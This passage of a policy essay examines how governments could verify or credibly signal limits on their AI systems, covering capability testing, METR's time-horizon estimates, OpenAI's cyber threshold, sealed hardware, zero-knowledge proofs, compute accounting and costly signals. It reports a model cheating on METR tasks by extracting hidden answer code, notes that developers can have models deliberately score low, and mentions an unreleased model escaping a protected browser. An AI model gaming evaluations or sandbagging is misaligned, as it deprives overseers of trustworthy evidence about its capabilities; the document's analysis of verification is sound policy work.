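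The calculation also assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, which is often untrue. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. The tester learns almost nothing by repeating a task in either group. If 30 failures come from six runs on each of five tasks, and all runs of a task end the same way, the tester has only five observations. The model might then be able to solve up to 45% of tasks of that type. This is why the invented claim about Model A used 300 different networks. A real attacker may also learn from each failure, which would make 20 attempts more dangerous than the table shows.

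### How the scoring rule changes the limit

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this decision can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

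METR usually counts cheating as failure, and by that rule the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained on long tasks. When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

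Whether a stolen answer should count as a success depends on what the receiver fears. A customer who wants working software should count it as a failure, but a rival worried about intrusions has reason to count it as a success, because the model found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. If OpenAI had told such a rival that the model's limit was about 11 hours, the figure would have been accurate under METR's usual rule but would have left out the behaviour that mattered most to the rival.

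The choice of tasks and success rate can matter even more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or unsolvable tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark, at the same success rate, are 33 times as long for OpenAI, or nearly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google. A sender that wanted to look weak could quote the 16-minute figure without lying.

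### How long a limit lasts

If a country's best model can do 12-hour tasks and task length doubles every four months, the limit will double three times in a year, to 96 hours.

Estimates of the doubling time differ. In January METR (2026) put it at 196 days over the whole series of models since GPT-2. A newer figure is 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes it to a report by The Information on METR's update of 20 November, so it is second-hand. For a model that starts at 12 hours, the estimates lead to quite different expiry dates:

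| Doubling time | Limit after 6 months | Limit after 12 months | Time until the limit reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 38 hours | 121 hours | 6.3 months |
| 4 months | 34 hours | 96 hours | 6.9 months |
| 196 days | 23 hours | 44 hours | 11.2 months |

The last column is the most useful for setting an expiry date. If both sides agree that a model that can do a 40-hour task would be dangerous, a claim based on a 12-hour limit should lapse within six months. Preferably it should lapse sooner, because the first measurement is uncertain.

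Some evidence supports choosing a still shorter period. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI cautioned that its staff may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Much of this progress came from unreleased models, so a rival that watched only public models would have underestimated it.

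In Naam's data, by contrast, the length of real research task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Forecasters can't settle which trend applies to a particular danger, so a claim should have an expiry date but also lapse when the developer finishes a stronger model, gives the old one better tools or trains it further. Barrett and colleagues add that a safety case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

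Renewing the claim may require a new test as well as a new date. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A tester using those tasks could have supported a 12-hour limit, but could not have checked a year later whether the limit had reached 96 hours. The November update includes much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

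### Withdrawing a claim

A sender also needs a way to tell a rival that a limit no longer holds. OpenAI did this publicly in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines High and Critical levels of cyber capability. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

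OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, which amounted to a claim that they lacked Critical-level capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had not established that Astra was that capable, but its evidence no longer supported a claim that it wasn't. After 25 days of further testing, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

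Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

OpenAI could withdraw the claim clearly because it had published the threshold beforehand. It also had an honest way to describe uncertainty between "below Critical" and "Critical", and a government could use the same wording with a rival. The threshold is still less precise than the claim about Model A, since OpenAI must judge how many systems are "many" and what counts as "hardened". OpenAI also noted that its published results came from a version with special access for cybersecurity work, so an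 outsider who tested the ordinary version might have found a much lower limit.

A claim can be in doubt from the start, as Anthropic's was. The company has a threshold for when its AI would double the speed of its research progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that in August the company reported that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) recounts that by early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it had already done so.

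The interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate includes values above and below two, so the estimate cannot settle whether the rate has doubled. Outsiders also have little chance of settling it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster.

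## Proving a limit without exposing secrets

A rival can check a government's claim about its AI only with some kind of access, and that access may reveal things the government has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control of every kind.

### Why access can make a deal impossible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to be sure it does not. They can agree that the first state will not arm and will admit monitors, and that the second will give it better terms in return. The deal holds only if the monitors catch cheating often enough to deter it, but do not learn so much that the second state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal.

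A simplified version of their formula shows how much monitoring is enough. Suppose an attempt to arm costs 1 unit, has a one-in-five chance of succeeding before the rival can react, and brings 70 units if it succeeds. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 70 − 1, or 13 units. Keeping the deal is worth 25 units, which the cheater loses if the attempt succeeds or if the monitors catch it first. If they catch a share *d* of the attempts that have not yet succeeded, the expected loss from cheating is (0.2 + 0.8*d*) × 25. To deter cheating, this loss must be at least 13 units, so *d* must be at least 40%. If the arming state can safely allow only enough access to catch 30%, there is no deal, even though both sides would benefit from one.

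Monitoring therefore does not have to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, because the state could open more sites. Deals fail because inspectors also see other things.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, since spies and newspapers could keep track of ships that took years to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers also worried that such a discovery would make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

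Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because what the inspectors learned could have helped Saddam Hussein's enemies depose him. They reject his claim that he kept inspectors guessing to deter Iran. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes but also protected his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a confidential assurance to Washington would not have been enough, because Washington would still have wanted to inspect the places he most needed to protect.

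The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can verify a limit while exposing fewer secrets. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and place, then concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Much of the technical work on AI verification aims to develop a similar tool.

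Such a sensor is harder to find for some technologies than for others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large and immobile, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may be making beer, a vaccine or a biological agent, and an inspector who finds out which may also see unrelated commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces. Daley places large AI data centres between the silo and the fermenter. They are conspicuous and use a lot of power, but a single one may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A trained model is probably closer to the fermenter, since the file does not show what its owner will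 use it for.

Even governments that accept inspections in principle may disagree about how many are enough. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The disagreement over numbers, along with other disputes, helped keep underground tests out of the treaty signed later that year.

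Daley points out that no technical expert had produced either number. An invented example shows why none could have. Suppose seismometers record 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three inspections have a 4% chance of finding it and seven have a 10% chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one are 37% and 68%. Whether seven inspections are enough depends on how many secret tests a government thinks it can tolerate, which seismology cannot determine.

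### Outside evaluators and joint tests

A developer can let a third party test its model instead of revealing the model to a rival. The two sides choose an evaluator and agree on the wording of the claim. The evaluator then tests the model on the developer's premises and gives the rival only the verdict. Brundage suggests using neutral auditors to attest that a claim is true without sharing all the evidence.

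The verdict is only as reliable as the evaluator's tests and reputation. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt whether a third party is impartial enough to report cheating. The state under inspection may fear that its adversary's spies have joined the inspectors, as they reportedly did in Iraq.

Outside evaluation is the most mature way to check a model because developers already use it, but an evaluator that satisfies customers may not satisfy a foreign government. An American reader may take METR's word about the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, but a Chinese official has less reason to trust an American organisation's account of an American company. Brundage, writing before the 2024 American election, thought no pre-release testing of commercial models had come close to the standard of proof he had in mind.

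A joint test includes the rival's own experts. The two sides might agree on a set of tasks, run them together on the owner's machines without moving the model, and both record the scores. The rival no longer has to trust a third party, but its experts may learn how the model works. The tests the rival brings also reveal which attacks it fears and perhaps which flaws it knows about.

This method is much less mature. Brundage cites as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He thinks militaries may eventually test each other's AI systems, but only on stronger foundations than existed when he wrote. He recommends starting with commercial systems.

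### Tests inside sealed hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read or alter what runs there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such a processor as a meeting place for a developer that will not show its model and an auditor that will not show its test:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program.
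2. The processor starts up with software that anyone can inspect and produces an attestation, a signed record of what it is running.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
4. The processor runs the test and releases a single overall score. It signs the score together with a hash of the model and a hash of the test. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does.)
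5. The signed result goes into a public log. People who use the model later can ask for an attestation that the model answering them has the same hash.

The log proves that a particular model received a particular score on a particular test, without either side showing its files to the other. But both sides have to trust the company that made the sealed hardware. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype that company was Amazon, which is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government. They suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers, so that each side can rely on the maker it trusts. Repeating the test makes the score more believable, but it also increases the risk of theft, because a flaw in any one of the processors could leak the model. Researchers have already found several kinds of attack on such processors.

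Schnabl and colleagues tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The sealed processor produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, and the researchers expect sealed AI chips could cut the overhead to about five times. But when they wrote, sealed AI chips could not work together on one model, and the largest models need many chips.

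The model also had to be compressed to fit into the sealed area, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an AI chip, though the set-up differed in some other ways too. A lower score helps a developer that wants to show how limited its model is, so a rival should insist on testing the full model or allow for the difference.

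### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A developer could avoid relying on a chip maker by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces such proofs for test results.

The developer translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that its calculations must satisfy. It runs the model on the test questions as usual, then produces a proof that a model with a particular hash gave each output. It can publish these proofs as a bundle or add a further proof that reveals only the final score. Anyone who later suspects the developer of switching models can pick one of its answers and demand a proof that the same model produced it. The model's parameters (the numbers that training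 adjusts) stay secret, but the proofs reveal its general design.

The difficulty is the amount of computing required. South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to make one proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and every token the model writes needs its own proof. Proving a 300-token answer would take more than nine days if the developer made the proofs one after another, although it could make them in parallel. South and colleagues concluded that their system was not yet usable for frontier models.

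Newer systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one called zkLLM needs 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, 28,000 times as many. The paper also offers a quicker check. The developer fixes a record of the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then later reveals the values along one path through the model. This check is less secret because it also discloses some of the parameters.

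A developer that knows the questions in advance can prepare its model for them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the questions secret until the developer has committed to a model. The auditor first chooses how to measure performance, and the developer then commits by sending a code that ties it to that model. The prototype takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters on a text of 512 tokens, but this is not the time for a complete proof. These methods cannot yet prove how a frontier model performs on a cyberattack lasting many hours, during which it may write millions of tokens and use other software.

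### Why a low score is easy to fake

South and colleagues were mainly thinking of developers who want to prove their models are good. Their method shows that a model *exists* that can achieve a certain score. This is enough to support a claim that a model is capable, because a developer without such a model cannot produce the proof.

Proof that a model scored poorly is almost worthless as evidence of a limit, since every developer has a weak model or can easily make one. Liang and colleagues' method stops a developer from adjusting its model after seeing the questions, but a developer that wants a low score can commit to a weak model from the start. It could also train a strong model to fail, or give it poor instructions. Even a mathematically perfect proof that a model gave certain answers doesn't show that anyone tried hard to draw out better ones.

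A rival can compare hashes to check that the model it tested is the same one that the public or a particular company uses. However, no evaluator, joint test, sealed processor or zero-knowledge proof can show that the developer has no second, stronger model on an undeclared machine. The rival also needs to know what else the developer could have trained, and the best evidence for this is how much computing power the developer has and how it has used it.

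### Accounting for computing power

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China that requires each to declare any training run above a certain amount of compute before it starts. Checks on such an agreement might work as follows:

1. Each side declares its large data centres and its planned training runs.
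2. Inspectors compare the declared chips with records of how many chips factories made and who bought them.
3. The chips produce attestations of the work they have done.
4. Inspectors choose random parts of this work and run them again to see whether they get the same result.
5. If the records do not add up, or intelligence points to a hidden site, either side can demand an inspection at short notice.

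*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines several layers of verification, so that a cheater has to defeat more than one. Some are on the chips, some are outside them, such as taps on network cables, and some depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

A rival has little reason to believe a declaration unless inspectors can check it against something else. If they check it against a count of chips, that count has to be quite accurate. Suppose inspectors cannot account for 50,000 chips, each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and the agreement covers runs above 10²⁶ calculations. The missing chips could reach that threshold in 58 days. If only 5,000 were missing, they would need about a year and seven months.

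Attestation works only if both sides trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a proposed security processor that would sit with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and report on what the chip does. It could also block forbidden work, which would help a state make a believable promise. Neither government would readily trust a device the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and point out that such a weakness might be even harder to spot in physical defences.

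One proposal is for the two sides to design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Another is for each side to supply its own security processor, with the device locking if the processors disagree. The processors would still need a physical case that both sides trusted, which might mean putting one side's case inside the other's.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart or otherwise thoroughly testing about one finished device in every 1,000. If someone slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 100, the chance is about 10%. Such sampling is a reasonable defence against a secret training run, which requires many compromised chips, but a poor one against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model.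 The sample would also miss chips from a secret factory and older chips that never had the device.

### What random checks can find

To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need a log of the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. They start from one copy, repeat the training on the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next copy. If the developer used the chips for something else, it should not match. The developer must commit to the log before the inspectors choose what to check, which it can do by publishing a hash of the log.

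Inspectors do not have to repeat much of the work. If 1% of the logged segments are false, a random check has a 99% chance of missing them, and 300 checks have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of missing them every time. They therefore find at least one false segment about 95% of the time. Smaller frauds are much harder to find:

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
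|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed for a large log depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the log's length. However, a developer that performed 10²⁸ calculations in a year could hide 10²⁶ of them in just 1% of its log, enough training to reach the threshold in the example above.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false segment they re-run. If they recognise only half, perhaps because they have to allow for slight differences between honest runs, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one false segment. Random checks of a log cannot detect work that was never logged, so they cannot replace the chip count.

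A hidden site therefore has to be found some other way. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations, and Brundage suggests paying people who report a secret data centre. Inspections then have to follow quickly because, as Daley notes, a rival that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model has had no warning.

### How a compute limit wears out

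Even a perfect account of computing power does not measure what an AI can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit on compute permits more capable models each year. If efficiency triples every year, a developer that stays at the limit can do the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years.

The rate is uncertain, and small differences compound:

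| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent training under the same limit after two years | Limit needed to keep it constant, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 times | 25 times | 4 × 10²⁴ |

These rates are illustrative, and the true rate may vary by task and from year to year. A developer may also keep its best methods secret, so the rival cannot look up how much the limit has loosened.

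The two sides could lower the limit every year, but it would then cover smaller training runs in more data centres, including many with no military purpose. Inspectors would need more access to be equally confident. Daley adds that a developer can improve a model's performance without a new training run to declare, by letting the model calculate for longer when it answers. A state that steals or distils a rival's model also needs much less compute than the original developer did.

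Compute records can still support a useful claim about limits if the sender combines them with tests. Tests can show what the sender's declared models do, and the chip count can set an upper limit on the training compute of any undeclared model. The rival then has to estimate how capable a model trained with that much compute could be. This leaves considerable doubt, but much less than if the sender offered only a test of a model it chose.

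### "We can't verify"

In September 2026, David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, rejected the idea of an agreement with China. He argued that, unlike in the Cold War with the Soviet Union, it would be impossible to check whether China kept any promise about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

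The most private methods of testing a model are still prototypes, the security processor that Aarne and Petrie describe is a proposal, and nobody can currently prove that a hidden model does not exist. A promise not to use AI in a certain way is even harder to check.

But Sacks's claim covers every promise about AI, and some promises are easier to check than others. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a promise to declare such runs can be at least partly checked. The comparison with the Soviet Union is also weaker than it sounds, because in 1963 the superpowers could not verify a ban on underground nuclear tests to both sides' satisfaction either. They made some later agreements only after satellites had improved or negotiators had found less intrusive inspections.

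Sacks would have a stronger argument if he said that AI agreements need better monitoring than anyone can provide. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more a state could gain by cheating, the more of its attempts the monitors have to catch. If successful cheating is worth 120 units instead of 70 in the example with the 40% requirement, cheating has an expected gain of 23 units, and the monitors have to catch 90% of attempts. The imperfect checks described above may well be inadequate if a lead in AI might be decisive, as Sacks's fear of handing China "the whole ball game" implies, but they may be good enough if a lead is likely to be temporary. So the disagreement is partly about how much an advantage in AI is worth.

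Some in China have a similar doubt about the United States. A social media account linked to Chinese state media, quoted by the Associated Press, argued that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies. Reports from outside evaluators in the United States could help show this, if Chinese officials found them credible.

### When better monitoring leaves less room for agreement

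Daley argues that better technology could make agreement harder, because AI that helps inspectors find violations also helps them infer secrets from the data they receive.

A series of attestations that reveals nothing about a model may still show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Reports of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst can combine these with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to work out when a new model is due. The inspected state must also consider that its rival will keep the data and analyse it again later with better systems.

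A state that fears espionage may provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital can then use this uncertainty to demand more access. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. This was possible, but it depended on the geology, the construction work and other signs that might give the test away. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Its supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test this way. Daley expects the same dispute over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find. If politicians respond by demanding more intrusive inspections,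 the other side has more reason to fear espionage and withhold data.

Coe and Vaynman's two requirements show when Daley is right. Suppose again that monitors have to catch 40% of attempts to cheat. Each data centre that a state opens lets them catch another 5% but uses up 4 units of secrecy, and the state can give up at most 40. It can open ten sites, which is enough to catch 50%, so a deal is possible. Now suppose that better analysis raises the gain from each site to 7% but doubles the loss of secrecy to 8 units. The state can open only five sites, the monitors can catch only 35%, and the deal fails despite the better analysis. If the loss had risen only to 5 units, the state could have opened eight sites, and the monitors could have caught 56%.

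Daley's argument is therefore a good reason to judge a monitoring system by how much cheating it lets a state detect for each secret the state gives up, and not only by how much cheating it can find. He does not show that AI will make this ratio worse, and the missile sensor of the 1980s improved it.

Daley proposes that designers aim for "filterability", meaning that inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without learning much else, and the inspected state can check what they collected and kept. Zero-knowledge proofs have this property in principle, but only for the data that passes through them. They do not stop a foreign intelligence agency from combining a proof with what it knows from other sources, and Daley thinks no one has yet proven that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. He also wants independent experts to test possible ways of cheating and publish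 how likely each is to succeed, while keeping the methods secret. Politicians could still disagree about the risk, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

States that distrust each other sometimes still agree to inspections. Vaynman argues in a later book that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or unrest, can make its rivals uncertain enough to try arms control. Rivals that had expected to be deceived then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

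AI developers may leave little time to prepare for such an opportunity. The international group of scientists working on how to check a complete nuclear test ban spent two decades developing and testing methods before governments adopted many of its ideas. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin in each country separately or through unofficial contacts. Chip makers, laboratories and government agencies would test possible verification systems to see what they detect, how quickly they detect it and what secrets they leak.

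## Making a promise to stay within a limit believable

If a country's AI can already do something dangerous, its government can't truthfully tell a rival that the AI lacks the ability, so it has to promise not to use that ability. The rival then has to judge what the government would lose by breaking the promise, and whether that loss would still matter to the government when it was tempted.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an extreme case in which the United States builds AI so powerful that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against every other country indefinitely. They think it far from clear that this is possible, but a rival that believed it was might launch a preventive attack. They look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it had such an advantage, a strategy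 they call restraint.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to back up its word, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added installment costs and reducible costs. The four differ in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what it does later:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example in AI |
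|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks the promise | A government publicly pledges never to use AI against foreign power grids |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | It builds an expensive centre for testing military AI |
| Installment costs | Later, often every year | No | It pays for continuous accounting of the chips in its data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers the cost by keeping the promise | It places AI chips abroad, and the host may seize them if it breaks the promise |

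CSET lists test facilities and chip accounting among its examples, while Patell and Guest proposed depositing chips. Quek's examples are about resolve, not reassurance. A state that builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory pays a sunk cost to build it and an installment cost to maintain it. A state that builds bomb shelters recovers part of the expense in a war, because it loses fewer people. A sender that promises restraint has to recover the cost by not acting.

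Patell and Guest's appendices show that only some of these signals can work. In their model, state A will soon gain a decisive advantage, and state B can attack before then. B does not know whether A is restrained or aggressive. A restrained A gains nothing from dominating B. Suppose each side would lose 30 units in a war, an aggressive A would gain 100 from dominating B, and B would lose 100 if A dominated it.

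Now suppose B will attack unless A pays for an expensive test centre. A restrained A would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the same war and gain dominance as well. So any price that a restrained state is willing to pay, an aggressive one will pay too, and B learns nothing from the building. Installment costs fail for the same reason. (Chip accounting may still be worth having for the evidence it provides about computing power, but its expense does not prove good intentions.)

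Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalize a state for breaking its promise. In the model, A keeps its promise if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 100. An aggressive A would then make and keep the same promise as a restrained one, so B could rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state it faces.

B could learn A's type from the promise only in the unusual case where an aggressive A prefers an early war both to paying the penalty and to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will later catch up. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be at least 130, and A would have to rate the danger of holding back at 30 or more.

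### When a breakthrough outgrows the penalty

The gain from breaking a promise can grow faster than the penalty. Suppose a government would lose 20 units, mostly in reputation, by breaking its promise. If it would gain only 10 today, it would end up 10 worse off, so it keeps its word. After a breakthrough in AI, it could gain 100 and end up 80 better off. The promise therefore fails when the rival most needs it to hold, and a rival that can foresee this has reason to worry before the breakthrough.

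Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. To solve it, the government would have to raise the penalty to at least 100 while it is still weak enough to want the rival's trust. This is difficult because the penalty may also shrink. Other countries can punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. Voters may not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, especially if the deception succeeds. And if AI makes the country much richer, losing a deposit that would hurt today may become trivial.

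Patell and Guest think a damaged reputation would still do a country some harm. A country that had to rule others by force might be worse off than one that used its AI to outgrow them peacefully. But they doubt that this harm would be enough by itself.

### When intentions change

A promise may also fail because the people who made it leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, because in the standard models a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. They add that rivals may expect power itself to change a government's aims, since no official has ever handled power on this scale.

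In their formula, B can accept waiting only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is no higher than the loss from war divided by B's loss from being dominated. With the figures above, that is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%. If the chance of a lasting turn to aggression is 5% a year, the cumulative chance is 26% after six years and just over 30% after seven. B could therefore accept a wait of six years but not seven.

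This formula applies to a promise that a restrained government would keep and an aggressive one would break. If the penalty is large enough to stop an aggressive government, as in the tying-hands model, replacing a restrained government with an aggressive one does no harm by itself. The danger is that new leaders will value dominance more, or care less about the penalty, than the two sides expected when they set it.

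### Making the forbidden act impossible

A government could make its promise believable without relying on penalties by giving up the ability to break it. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. For AI, the government could ensure that its systems lack certain abilities, such as designing new strategic weapons. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for domination, whoever gives the order.

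Nobody knows how to reliably remove a model's dangerous abilities or train it to refuse to use them. These abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to find them before removing them. Refusals are also unreliable, because users often get models to do things their developers meant to prevent, and the owner could train the refusals away. The rival would also need proof that the owner had no second, unrestricted system, which is again the problem of hidden models.

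Even an AI system that always refused to help with an attack might invent technology that its owner could use in one. A guarantee that covered such inventions would have to block much useful research.

The guarantee must also apply to later AI systems, because a restriction is worthless if the restricted system helps to build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest consider training each system to help build a new one only if the new one has the same restriction. They warn that this could be difficult, and also dangerous because developers may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Somebody malicious could also use the same method to lock in their own goals.

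### Measures a government could take now

None of the measures that Patell and Guest suggest for the near future would make a promise fully believable, but they think several together might be enough. The easiest is to keep talking. A government can give private assurances it doesn't mean, but regular meetings give its rival fresh evidence about its aims and may show the government whether the rival is still reassured.

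The United States could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The United States has already promised such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Rules on who may remove this instruction, and public notice when somebody does, would make it somewhat harder to remove. A chip that blocked forbidden uses would be a stronger safeguard, but it may take several years to develop.

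Other measures concern the people and procedures behind a decision to attack. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could stop withholding details of secret AI-derived weapons programmes from most members of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. It could also adopt a policy against striking first. But a rival may take a new rule for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming, and become more afraid.

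Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force, which would make it harder for a single leader to act and more politically damaging to ignore objections. The requirement would need careful wording to cover AI-run attacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. Congress would also have to address covert action, because the president can sometimes notify only a small group of congressional leaders.

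A government can reverse all these measures, and some, such as its choice of officials, may be barely visible abroad. Spending money on them does little to make its promise believable if it would have spent the money anyway. For example, research on making models obey instructions benefits a government whether or not it intends to dominate anyone.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and do not claim that it should.

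The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. If the deposit comes back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then and attack. Computer chips could solve this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely while their owner used them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. The United States might use its new power to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at once.

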